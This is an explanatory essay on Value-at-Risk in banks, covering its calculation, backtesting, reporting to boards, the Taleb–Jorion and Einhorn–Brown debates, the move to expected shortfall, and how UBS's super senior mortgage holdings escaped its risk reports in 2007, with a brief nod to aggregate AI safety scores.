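# Single risk figures in reports to boards: Value-at-Risk in banks and aggregate safety scores in AI

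## What Value-at-Risk is and how it reached the boardroom

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability. A bank with a one-day VaR of $11 million at 95% should expect to lose more than $11 million on about one trading day in twenty. Large American banks developed the measure in the 1980s to track market risk, the risk that movements in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices or commodity prices will reduce the value of their holdings. The RiskMetrics Group's practitioner guide *Risk Management* (1999) reported that virtually all major financial institutions relied on VaR to measure risk daily. VaR was also the risk figure that executives and directors saw most often.

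VaR is a summary figure, a single number or grade that represents many separate risks in a report to decision-makers. Directors cannot inspect thousands of trades, so they need something short. But a reader who sees only the total is unlikely to notice that a part is missing or that someone has changed the calculation. Several large banks had this problem between 2007 and 2023. Aggregate AI safety scores, which combine several tests or judgments of an AI model or company into one figure, now raise the same concern.

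### The definition and a worked example

In statistical terms VaR is a quantile of the distribution of losses. Let L be the loss over the period, with a profit counting as a negative loss, and let α be the confidence level, the probability chosen for the figure. Then:

VaR(α) = the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

In *Value at Risk (A)*, a Columbia Business School teaching note, Glasserman (1999) describes Value-at-Risk as a percentile of a portfolio's profits and losses.

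If a $1 billion portfolio has daily returns that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, one standard deviation is $10 million. In a normal distribution, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.65 standard deviations below the average, and 1% lie more than 2.33 below it. The one-day VaR is therefore $16.5 million at 95% confidence (1.65 × $10 million) and $23.3 million at 99% (2.33 × $10 million). The portfolio is the same in both cases, so a VaR figure means very little without its confidence level and period.

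### Three ways to compute it

The variance-covariance method extends this example to a portfolio of many positions. The bank uses past prices to estimate the volatility of each risk factor (such as an exchange rate or a share index) and the correlation between every pair of factors. It then works out how sensitive the portfolio is to each factor, combines these estimates into one standard deviation and multiplies by 1.65 or 2.33. The combined VaR of two positions depends heavily on their correlation. If each has a VaR of $10 million, the VaR of the pair is $20 million when they move in perfect step, about $14 million when their movements are unrelated, and zero when one exactly offsets the other. The method is fast, but it is less accurate for options, whose prices do not move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset.

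In historical simulation, the bank recalculates the value of today's positions under the market movements of each day in some past period, without assuming that those movements follow a bell curve. With 500 past days it obtains 500 hypothetical profits and losses, and the 95% VaR is roughly the 25th-largest loss. The 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest, so it depends on only a few days. A kind of crisis that did not occur in those 500 days has no effect on the result.

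In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer generates the scenarios, often thousands of them, by drawing random market movements from a distribution the modeller has chosen. The bank revalues the portfolio under each one and reads off the percentile as before. The method works well for options and does not require a long price history, but it takes more computing time than the other methods, and the result depends on the chosen distribution.

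Within any of these methods, a few settings can change the figure substantially. The most obvious is the confidence level, whose effect does not always match the ratio in the worked example. In the RiskMetrics Group's guide, a specimen report for a fictitious "Global Bank" uses historical simulation and gives a VaR of $2.25 million at 95% and $4.64 million at 99%. Scaling up the 95% figure with the bell-curve multipliers would have given only about $3.2 million at 99%.

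The data window is a second setting. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) that a short window can produce a very low VaR if it coincides with an unusually calm period, while a long one responds slowly when conditions change. J.P. Morgan gave most weight to recent days. Its average one-day VaR rose 65% in 1998, to $38 million, which the bank attributed partly to growth in its business and partly to the extreme volatility of August to October.

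The holding period is the third. Banks commonly convert a one-day figure to a longer period by multiplying it by the square root of the number of days, which turns the $23.3 million above into about $74 million over ten days. This shortcut is valid only if each day's price movement is independent of the previous day's, and by 1999 the US Federal Reserve was discouraging it.

Even with all the settings fixed, the VaR figure can depend on the software. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) describes a 1997 test in which the researchers Marshall and Siegel gave software vendors identical portfolios and market data and asked for the one-day 95% VaR. The answers should have been identical, but their standard deviation was 1% of the median for currency forwards and 21% for interest rate swaps. These percentages are rough because only six to eight vendors answered for each portfolio.

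### Exceptions and backtesting

An exception is a day when the actual loss is larger than the VaR figure. Over 250 trading days, about a year, even an accurate model should produce 12 or 13 exceptions at 95% confidence and 2 or 3 at 99%. Backtesting compares the actual number of exceptions with the number the model predicts.

Chance makes the comparison hard to interpret, because an accurate model can have a bad year and a poor model a lucky one. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) deals with this by sorting banks' 99% models into three zones according to their exceptions over 250 days:

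| Zone | Exceptions | Meaning for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | No sign of a problem from the test itself |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | Possible with a good or a bad model; the bank should explain, and its capital requirement may rise |
| Red | 10 or more | Almost certainly a faulty model |

The Committee acknowledged that the test is weak. If a supervisor rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, a model that covers only 97% of days instead of the intended 99% would still pass 37.5% of the time. With normally distributed results, the correct VaR is nearly 25% larger than the one such a model produces. Supervisors still count exceptions over 250 observations under the current rulebook of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. A multiplier in the capital calculation rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 at ten exceptions.

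Banks must also decide which profits and losses to count. Actual daily results include fees, which can hide a faulty model, and gains or losses from trades made during the day, which can cause exceptions unrelated to the model. The Committee therefore urged banks to run a second test on hypothetical results, meaning what they would have gained or lost if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged.

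A count of exceptions also leaves out how large they were and whether they came close together. In the market turmoil of 1998, UBS's investment bank had three exceptions in six months against a 99% VaR. One was a one-day loss of nearly 600 million Swiss francs, almost half of the capital UBS had set aside for market risk. Chase Manhattan had two exceptions that year, about what its model predicted. Credit Suisse First Boston's losses never came near its VaR. The RiskMetrics Group counted this as a fault, because people stop paying attention to a figure that is always too high.

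### From trading desks to the 4:15 report

Before VaR, each trading desk measured risk in its own way. Bond traders used duration, the sensitivity of a bond's price to its yield, and options traders used delta, the sensitivity of an option's price to the price of the underlying asset. These measures worked well enough within a desk, but as Holton points out, nobody can add a crude oil delta to a yen delta. Banks could add up notional amounts, the face amounts used to calculate payments on derivatives, but they learned little from the total because contracts with the same notional amount can carry very different risks.

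In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission set capital requirements for securities firms that were meant to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses from a 30-day liquidation. Holton regards this as a rudimentary VaR, and firms soon adapted it for internal use. In 1986 and 1987 Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust described more sophisticated versions for bond portfolios in papers for the bank's clients, but the papers attracted little notice.

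In the late 1980s, J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide VaR system. Every day its trading units e-mailed in their sensitivities to several hundred risk factors, and the system combined them into one standard deviation, from which it calculated a single VaR. Popular accounts trace the idea to the stock market crash of October 1987, after which Dennis Weatherstone, a senior executive who later became chairman, is said to have asked how much the bank could lose by the next day's close. Holton's chronology is consistent with that story but doesn't confirm it. Holton writes that from 1990, a report prepared for the daily 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting in New York showed VaR alongside profits and losses, and was then sent to Weatherstone.

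Steve Thieke, who usually chaired the meeting, described this "4:15 report" in the RiskMetrics Group's guide. J.P. Morgan had more than 120 risk-taking units in 14 locations, and Weatherstone, the chairman, had asked, "tell me what our risks are and how we did." The report was a single page covering positions and risk levels in every major market, limits, profits and losses, and a commentary in plain English. Weatherstone therefore received the numbers with an explanation, after a meeting of managers who knew the positions and could point out what the report had missed.

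### RiskMetrics and the 1996 Basel amendment

In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers, officials and academics, published a study of derivatives that Weatherstone had led. It recommended that dealers assess market risk with both VaR and stress tests, which estimate the loss in a specified bad scenario without giving its probability. A survey for the study found that only 30% of 80 derivatives dealers were using VaR to support risk limits.

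J.P. Morgan then gave its method away under the name RiskMetrics. Holton has the service starting in October 1994, whereas Glasserman dates the free release on the World Wide Web to May 1995. October 1994 is the better date for the launch, because *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), written by RiskMetrics' own researchers, gives the same month. Glasserman may have had a later web edition in mind. The first release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free set of data. WatersTechnology's *Morgan' Riskmetrics Crunches Numbers On Suns ... For Now*, a trade-press report from the time, put the daily download at 328 volatilities and 53,628 correlations, one for every possible pair. Holton sees no technical breakthrough in RiskMetrics, but it made VaR known, and cheap to adopt, well beyond the banks that had invented it.

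Regulators gave Value-at-Risk official standing. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against market risk. Many banks objected that the formula was cruder than their own models, and in April 1995 the Committee proposed letting them use those models instead. It adopted the change in January 1996 and gave supervisors until the end of 1997 to put it into effect. In the United States, the three federal banking agencies published their joint rule on 6 September 1996, according to *bulletin 1996 49* (1996) from one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

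A bank using its own model had to compute VaR every day at 99% confidence, for a ten-day holding period, from at least one year of data. Its capital charge was the higher of two amounts:

- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average daily VaR of the previous sixty business days.

For the $1 billion portfolio above, a constant ten-day VaR of about $74 million would mean a charge of roughly $221 million. Banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high. The Basle Committee kept it, partly as a cushion against long runs of losses and partly because it did not fully trust the models. Banks also needed their supervisor's approval and a risk department independent of the traders.

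VaR had been a tool for managers at J.P. Morgan. Under the amendment, it also determined how much capital a bank had to hold. Capital is expensive, so a lower VaR saved the bank money.

### From the desk to the board

The RiskMetrics Group's guide sets out what a typical large bank reported at each level in the late 1990s. Comparing one level with the next shows how much detail drops away:

| Reader | How often | What the reader sees | What has dropped out |
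|---|---|---|---|
| Trading desk | During the day and daily | VaR by position, instrument, maturity and trader | Little |
| Business managers and risk department | Daily | VaR by desk, country, maturity and type of instrument | Most individual positions |
| Senior executives | Daily, with committee meetings weekly to monthly | Total VaR, its split by business, asset class and country, limits, commentary | Most detail about desks and maturities |
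| Board | Quarterly | Overall risk and performance against markets and peers | Daily movements and most of the breakdown |
| Readers of the annual report | Yearly | Average, highest and lowest VaR, split by type of risk | Internal limits, commentary and the direction of positions |

Many banks send the quarterly report first to a board risk committee, the directors who oversee risk-taking for the full board.

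Some information is missing before anyone writes the first report. The risk department has to gather positions from many computer systems (one large Canadian bank drew on 70 every day), and some arrive late or incomplete. Some risks never enter the model because the data are unavailable or too expensive. The RiskMetrics Group accepted these gaps in order to have a report before the end of the day, which seems reasonable for daily management. The gaps are harder to accept when the figure is reported four levels up, to people who cannot know what the risk department left out.

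Offsetting positions shrink the number further. In one sample report for Global Bank, a corporate bond desk has bonds with a VaR of about $633,000 and hedges with a VaR of about $677,000. Because the two largely cancel out, the desk's VaR is $157,000. The VaRs of the bank's five business units add up to $3.76 million, but the figure for the whole bank is $2.25 million, largely because one group of traders has bet against markets in which the others hold large inventories. The executives' version shows these offsets, but someone who receives only the total cannot tell whether it reflects a small position or two large ones that cancel out.

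Published accounts gave even less detail. The RiskMetrics Group compared the 1998 annual reports of five large banks. All five gave average, highest and lowest VaR, but only UBS and Credit Suisse First Boston plotted daily results against it, and only Citigroup included a scenario analysis.

### Limits, and what a director can do with the figure

A risk limit is a ceiling on a risk measure, and going over it is a breach. Banks usually set VaR limits in a hierarchy. In the RiskMetrics Group's example, the board approves limits for the whole firm, senior management approves them for business units, and division managers approve them for trading desks. The lower limits can add up to more than the one above because the risks are expected to partly offset each other. For example, a business area with a limit of $20 million can contain three groups with limits of $10 million, $12 million and $8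 million.

The guide advises traders who are near or over a limit to discuss the position with risk staff and management, who may want it reduced or hedged, but a breach does not automatically force a sale. Limits also change, and Chase Manhattan updated its own at least twice a year. Because VaR is the output of a model, it can fall back below the limit without any change in positions if markets calm or the bank adopts a new model, as JPMorgan did in 2012. Chase also limited the size and concentration of positions in case the statistical assumptions failed.

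VaR appealed to directors because it was a sum of money. They would need training to interpret a delta or a duration, but they could compare a VaR of $16.5 million with last quarter's figure, the board's approved limit, or the bank's profits or capital. VaR also meant the same thing for a bond desk as for a currency desk, so directors could ask which business was taking the most risk and whether it earned enough to justify that risk.

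Comparisons between banks take more care. In 1998 J.P. Morgan reported an average VaR of $38 million at 95% confidence, and Chase reported $25.7 million at 99%. Converting J.P. Morgan's figure to 99% confidence with the bell-curve multipliers gives about $54 million, roughly twice Chase's.

The vocabulary could also mislead. The RiskMetrics Group defined VaR as a "worst-case loss" at a given confidence level, and a busy reader may remember "worst-case loss" and forget the confidence level. Goldman Sachs, in a 1996 research report that Glasserman quotes, preferred to think of its own VaR as "a regularly occurring event with which we should be comfortable." This reading is safer, because a 95% VaR of $16.5 million means directors should expect a larger loss about once a month. VaR doesn't show whether that loss will be $17 million or $300 million. Judging its likely size requires another measure,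 such as expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

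## What Value-at-Risk leaves out

### The size of the largest losses

Two hypothetical portfolios each make a small profit on 980 days out of 1,000 and lose $10 million on another 15. On the remaining five days, portfolio A loses $12 million and portfolio B loses $500 million. Both have a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence, because losses stay at or below that amount on 99.5% of days. The expected shortfall at 99%, here the average loss over the worst ten days, is $11 million for A and $255 million for B.

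Backtesting doesn't distinguish the two portfolios either. Both lose more than their VaR on one day in 200, so on average they produce the same number of exceptions. In about 29% of years with 250 trading days, B will have no $500 million loss, and that year's results won't show that one was possible.

B is an extreme case, but anyone who collects small premiums for insuring others against rare disasters has returns of roughly this shape.

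### Pooled risks

Suppose a bank makes two independent loans of $100, each with a 4% chance of total loss. Each borrower repays with 96% probability, so the 95% VaR of each loan is zero. The chance that both repay is 92.16% (0.96 × 0.96), below 95%, so the VaR of the two loans together is $100. If the bank instead lent the whole $200 to one borrower, its VaR would be zero. A bank with a VaR limit of $50 could therefore make the single large loan but not the two smaller ones, although it is far more likely to lose $200 on the single loan.

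Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four conditions that a sound risk measure should meet, and called a measure that meets them "coherent". If X and Y are the losses on two positions and ρ is the risk measure, the conditions are:

- **Monotonicity:** if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so pooling two positions never adds risk.
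- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ > 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(X − k) = ρ(X) − k, so adding an amount k in cash lowers the risk by k.

VaR meets every condition except subadditivity, which it fails for the two loans. Expected shortfall meets all four. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 4% in which the bank loses $100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is $80. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% in which both borrowers default and 4.84% in which one does, so the average loss is $103.20.

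| Measure at 95% | One loan | Two loans, figures added | Two loans, measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Expected shortfall | $80 | $160 | $103.20 |

David Heath, one of the four, listed two practical consequences in the abstract of a talk, *Coherent Measures of Risk*: VaR can discourage diversification, and a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. With the loans, two desks could each report a VaR of zero while the bank as a whole had a VaR of $100.

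If returns follow a normal distribution, VaR is a multiple of the standard deviation and always satisfies subadditivity. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, tested the property in theory and by simulation. It concluded that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. The violation in the loan example depends on a default probability just below the 5% cut-off. It disappears at 97% confidence, where each loan has a VaR of $100. A currency desk can probably ignore the problem, but it matters more for a bank with a large holding of highly rated debt, which usually pays in full and occasionally loses a great deal.

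### Calm data and slow sales

VaR can be wrong even when the model is otherwise sound, because it is estimated from a window of past data. Take a $1 billion portfolio whose daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.5% throughout a calm year. Its one-day 99% VaR is $11.65 million (2.33 × $5 million). If the standard deviation then rises to 2%, the correct figure is $46.6 million, and losses exceed the old figure on about 28% of days instead of 1%. An estimate from a one-year window that weights every day equally adjusts slowly. After 25 days of the new conditions, the window still contains 225 calm days and gives a VaR of only about $18.4 million.

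Bookstaber (2009), in testimony to Congress, concluded that VaR is a good measure of risk "except when it really matters". Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained the crisis of 2007 and 2008 to Congress by saying that the data in banks' models generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria", and that fitting the models to periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. In *Risk Mismanagement*, a New York Times article on VaR and the crisis, Nocera (2009) quoted Marc Groz, a risk consultant, who considered 2005 and 2006 a poor guide to the two years that followed.

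The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is an earlier example. Rahl reports in *Value-at-Risk* that, after several calm and profitable years, the fund's results had a daily standard deviation of $45 million, against capital of $5 billion. If those results followed a bell curve, the one-day 99% VaR would be about $105 million, or 2% of its capital. In 1998 LTCM lost most of its capital within months.

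LTCM also held positions too large to sell quickly. A ten-day VaR assumes that the holder can sell or hedge everything within ten days. The earlier portfolio had a ten-day 99% VaR of about $74 million. If the bank needs 60 days to sell it and sells an equal part each day, its 99% loss over the whole sale is about $106 million. Even that calculation assumes that the bank's own selling does not push the price down, but in a crisis it usually does, because other firms are trying to sell the same assets.

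### How a VaR limit can add to tail risk

VaR has these weaknesses even when nobody exploits them, but a VaR limit also gives traders a reason to prefer risks whose losses lie beyond the confidence level.

Suppose a trader's results follow a normal distribution and the book has a 99% VaR of $10 million, which is also its limit. The trader now sells a contract that brings in $1 million at once and costs $500 million if some unrelated event occurs, with a probability of 0.1%. The book's VaR falls to about $9.2 million, giving the trader room for more trades, because the premium improves almost every outcome and the disaster is too unlikely to affect VaR much. But the book's expected shortfall at 97.5% rises from about $10 million to about $29 million.

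A passage of Nocera's article, quoted in Mother Jones, describes positions that resemble selling disaster insurance. Their losses fell outside the 99% probability and so did not appear in the VaR figure, and people did not see how large the positions had become. A trader who takes such positions need not be dishonest. If a bank judges its traders by profit relative to VaR, those who sell disaster insurance will appear skilled until a disaster happens.

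### Taleb against Jorion, 1997

The best-known argument about VaR took place a decade before the crisis, in the magazine *Derivatives Strategy*. Nassim Taleb, an options trader, had attacked the measure in an interview, and Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who had written a textbook on VaR, defended it. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) replied that they agreed on many core points but drew different conclusions. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend its use as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

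Jorion argued that much of the benefit of VaR comes from producing the figure, because an institution that computes it has to find out what it is exposed to and set up a proper risk department. He also argued that daily volatility can be estimated much more precisely than daily returns. In his view, VaR would have prevented the 1994 losses at Orange County, California, and Procter & Gamble, both of which had made leveraged bets on interest rates.

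Jorion is right about volatility if it is constant. With 250 days of normally distributed returns, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is only about 4.5%. Taleb denied that volatility is constant enough for this to help. He had often seen movements of seven standard deviations or more in portfolios of 75 securities, even in quiet markets, whereas a normal distribution would produce a loss of that size about once in 780 billion days. Correlations were unreliable too. Bonds rose sharply when shares crashed in 1987, and traders who expected the same in the smaller crash of 1989, including Taleb, were wrong.

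Taleb thought the two 1994 losses were a weak argument for VaR, because simple arithmetic would have revealed the danger without a probability model. An investor with ten-to-one leverage can go bankrupt after a 10% fall. He also rejected the claim that VaR works "on average", because the aim of risk management is survival. He cited the Chicago legend of a trader who made $8 million in eight years and lost $80 million in eight minutes. He predicted that banks would use VaR as an alibi, telling shareholders and taxpayers that their losses had been unforeseeable.

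Taleb wanted to replace VaR with a list of crisis scenarios, each with the resulting loss and no probability attached. This idea has some mathematical support, since Artzner and colleagues showed that any coherent risk measure amounts to taking the worst average loss across some set of scenarios. But somebody has to think of the scenarios, and one of Taleb's own rules for traders is that the next large loss will not resemble the last. A list of scenarios is also harder than VaR to turn into limits for dozens of desks.

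Later events supported Taleb's position on extreme losses. Taleb (2009) told Congress that banks routinely lose all their past earnings in a single blow-up, as they had in 1982 and 1991. These examples also suggest that such crises are easier to foresee than his phrase "black swan" implies. Mother Jones objected that crises of this kind had occurred at least once a decade for a century or more. If so, banks could have corrected part of the problem by using data from a period that included earlier crises.

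Jorion offered a different defence in a later article in the *Journal of Risk*. He cited research by Christoffersen and Diebold that found little evidence that anyone can predict volatility more than ten days ahead. He argued that capital requirements should therefore be reasonably smooth over time, and that the focus on ever more accurate one-day forecasts had obscured this. The argument is sensible for setting capital, but it is less useful to a director who wants to know how much the bank could lose next quarter.

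### Einhorn against Brown, 2008

David Einhorn, who founded the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, and Aaron Brown, a former Morgan Stanley risk manager, debated VaR in 2008 in the magazine of the Global Association of Risk Professionals. Einhorn argued that VaR focuses attention on manageable risks near the centre of the distribution, and so encourages firms to take large but remote risks. He compared it to an air bag that fails only in a crash. In a passage that Nocera quotes, he wrote that VaR was potentially catastrophic when it gave senior managers and watchdogs a false sense of security.

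Brown defended VaR as a marker of the limit of ordinary daily losses. Up to that limit, a bank has plenty of data and conventional statistics work well. Beyond it, the bank should use stress tests and judgement rather than trust the same model to predict how bad losses could get. Treating VaR as a maximum loss is therefore a misreading. Brown also valued the routine of calculating VaR every evening, because it forces a bank to collect and price all its positions, and the next day's result tests the model. Backtesting exposes a bad VaR model within a year or two, whereas nobody can check a forecast of a once-in-a-century loss within a working lifetime.

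Goldman Sachs's experience in December 2006 gives Brown's argument some support, because the warning came more from a run of small losses, and from people who acted on it, than from the VaR figure. The bank's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row, its chief financial officer, David Viniar, told Nocera. If gains and losses were equally likely and each day independent, such a run would have a probability of about one in a thousand. The sums were small, but Goldman checked every day whether its profits and losses were consistent with its risk models. About 15 people met for three hours and went through every trading position, their VaR figures and their other models. They decided to sell or hedge mortgage securities, and Goldman avoided the losses that other firms took the following summer.

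Most of the risk experts Nocera interviewed defended VaR. They saw great value in managing risk 99% of the time, however imperfectly, according to a passage reproduced in Elfenbein's *The Strange Death of Risk Management*. Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics called the crisis a failure of management more than of risk management, saying people had taken on too much leverage and stopped being careful.

This defence is more convincing for a risk department than for a board. Risk managers see each exception, know which positions the model handles badly and can call a meeting. Directors who see a total once a quarter take no part in this work, and they were among the readers Einhorn had in mind.

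### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

Regulators addressed the problem of calm data first. In 2009 the Basel Committee published amendments, known as Basel 2.5, that required banks to compute a second figure, stressed VaR, and to add a capital charge for it to the existing one. Stressed VaR is the VaR of today's positions under market movements from a continuous twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2008. The $1 billion portfolio has a calm-period VaR of $11.65 million and a stressed VaR of $46.6 million. Scaling these to ten days and multiplying by three gives a total charge of about $111 million under the old rule and about $553 million under the new one.

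Stressed VaR is still a quantile, so portfolios A and B would still have had the same figure. The Committee's next reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replaced VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall at 97.5%. For a normal distribution, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 of a 99% VaR. The change therefore makes little difference to a portfolio with normally distributed returns but a large difference to one with rare, large losses. For portfolio B, the expected shortfall at 97.5% is about $106 million, compared with a VaR of $10 million.

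The FRTB also dropped the single ten-day holding period. Banks assign each risk factor a liquidity horizon, which is the time they would need to sell or hedge the exposure under stress. These horizons range from 10 days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for some types of credit. Banks must also calibrate the figure to a period of stress.

### The new rules in December 2026

The Committee adopted the FRTB in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Its members first agreed to apply it from January 2022. By December 2026, Canada and Japan had begun using it to set capital, but the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had not.

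US banking agencies withdrew a 2023 proposal that had met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) called "significant backlash", and issued a new one on 19 March 2026. The new proposal would replace the VaR-based measure with expected shortfall and introduce the different liquidity horizons, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). The market risk rules would cover the largest banks and any other bank whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or is at least 10% of its assets. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month, according to a Reuters report, Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

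The European Union postponed the rules twice and set 1 January 2027 as the starting date. In June 2026 the Commission adopted temporary relief to run until the end of 2029. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lets banks apply a multiplier that offsets any increase in capital compared with their current approach. A bank that now uses VaR models can therefore use the old calculation to limit the new charge for three years. Banks may also run their internal models weekly instead of daily, which weakens the discipline that Brown valued. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, extendable to six, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

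The United Kingdom will apply most of its version of Basel 3.1 from 1 January 2027, but the part on internal models will not apply until 1 January 2028. Banks keep their existing model permissions in the meantime (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). In June the regulator opened a consultation on further adjustments to the internal-model rules (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026).

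Even when the rules are in force, expected shortfall may set capital for only a few trading desks, because banks can choose a standard formula instead. Banks that use internal models need enough observed prices for each risk factor and must hold extra capital for factors that fall short. Wilkes (2026) reported in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected the latest revisions to increase adoption only slightly. Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the European relief had done little to encourage internal models.

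### Why expected shortfall is harder to test

A VaR forecast is easy to check, because each day's loss either exceeds the figure or does not. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it is an average over rare days, and a year of trading contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%. A single very large loss can dominate that average, and a year without one can make a bad forecast look good. In the 29% of years when portfolio B has no $500 million losses, it loses $10 million on each of its worst days, and a bank that forecast an expected shortfall of $106 million would appear far too cautious.

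Expected shortfall forecasts are also harder to compare than VaR forecasts. A bank can compare two VaR models by scoring their forecasts with a formula under which the true VaR earns the best average score. Statisticians have proved that no such formula exists for expected shortfall alone, although one does exist for VaR and expected shortfall together. The Basel rules avoid this problem by using expected shortfall to set capital while still testing models by counting the days when losses exceed VaR.

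Expected shortfall is also a summary figure. Suppose one portfolio loses $10 million on each of its worst 25 days in 1,000, and another breaks even on 24 of its worst 25 and loses $250 million on the other. Both have an expected shortfall of $10 million at 97.5%, but only the second might bankrupt a small bank. The figure also covers only the positions the bank has put into its model. Bookstaber told Congress that leaving positions out of VaR was pervasive among the larger institutions. Some of the missing positions had not caused immediate concern because they were rated AAA and people believed the risk was low.

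## UBS in 2007: $50 billion of mortgage securities missing from the risk reports

By the summer of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of AAA-rated securities built from American mortgages. These securities hardly appeared in the risk reports its executives read, and they became the bank's largest single source of loss in the financial crisis. The main independent account is *Subprime Crisis* (2008) by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised Swiss banks at the time. The Commission had first required UBS to investigate itself. UBS delivered a confidential report on 4 April 2008 and published a summary of about 50 pages for shareholders two weeks later.

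The bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the confidential report with two law firms and PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. Much of the evidence therefore comes from UBS. The Commission also made its own inquiries and interviewed the former chairman, two chief executives and the heads of risk control and internal audit.

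### From mortgages to super senior tranches

Subprime mortgages are loans to home buyers with weak credit. Banks pooled thousands of them and sold bonds backed by each pool in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes losses first and the highest takes them last, so the top tranche of a subprime pool could earn an AAA rating. Banks then bought lower tranches, often rated BBB, from many pools and repackaged them in the same way into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The CDO's super senior tranche took losses last, after other tranches that were also rated AAA.

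In a later report to shareholders, UBS (2010) described a typical CDO in which the tranches below the super senior made up about 41% of the total. The CDO could lose that much of its value before the super senior holder lost anything. But each BBB tranche inside the CDO was only about 3% to 6% of its mortgage pool, with protection of about 9% to 12% beneath it.

Suppose each BBB tranche is 4% of its pool and has 10% protection beneath it, and all the pools suffer the same losses:

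| Loss on the mortgage pools | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 11% | 25% | 0% |
| 12% | 50% | 15% |
| 13% | 75% | 58% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% |

The super senior tranche goes from no loss to total loss while mortgage losses rise by less than two and a half percentage points. The tranche would be much safer if the pools failed independently. If a quarter of the BBB tranches became worthless and the rest paid in full, the CDO would lose 25% and the super senior holder would lose nothing. So the tranche's safety depended on American housing markets not falling together.

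### How UBS reached $50 billion

In June 2005 UBS announced an in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM), which took more than 100 of the investment bank's best and most senior people, according to Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008). Huw Jenkins, the investment bank's new head, commissioned a study of how to position the business after they left, which recommended expanding in bonds and other fixed-income products to catch up with the leading banks. The investment bank then built up its own American mortgage business alongside DRCM's.

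UBS's CDO desk bought mortgage securities and held them in a "warehouse" until it had enough for a CDO. It then moved them into a separate company and sold tranches of the CDO to investors, but usually kept the super senior tranche, which paid too little interest to attract many buyers. Zuberbühler, head of the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, explained in his speech *Global credit crisis* (2008) that a bank had to keep these tranches if it wanted to sell the higher-yielding ones at a profit.

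That is only part of the explanation. The desk evidently wanted these securities, because UBS bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion from other institutions. Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* reproduces the extracts from the April 2008 shareholder report that give this figure.

Super senior tranches were attractive because UBS could borrow cheaply. The bank had an AA+ rating, and it lent money to all its businesses on the same terms, however they used it. The desk could borrow at that rate, buy a tranche that paid slightly more, and book the difference as profit. Because the margin is small, such a trade has to be large to be worth doing. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would earn $1 million a year on $1 billion, and $50 million on $50 billion.

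The desk also hedged some tranches by buying protection from specialist bond insurers. For the largest group of tranches, which UBS called AMPS, it bought protection against only the first losses, typically 2% to 4% of the position, and considered the position fully hedged. UBS staff had chosen this level based on statistical analyses of past price movements. By the end of 2007, the AMPS positions accounted for about 63% of the bank's super senior losses.

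UBS staff reviewed the AMPS trades for approval one at a time, and began each review only after the desk had acquired the securities, which was too late to restrain this growth. The Commission thought that reviewing the whole activity once, as a new business, might have led to a limit on its size. UBS also had no overall limit on the face value of the CDO warehouse. Holdings of super senior tranches were still rising in the second quarter of 2007.

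### Why the positions hardly registered in VaR

The bank's risk model used the AAA rating as an input. UBS treated a super senior tranche much like other AAA debt, such as a government bond, although the two behave very differently when markets deteriorate. Most of the model's data series covered only the previous five years, which had been calm. The model calculated very little risk from these inputs.

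UBS staff therefore regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", meaning they added almost nothing to the bank's VaR. The Commission found that, as a result, the positions did not appear in key internal risk reports. Because their VaR was low, UBS also needed little capital to hold them.

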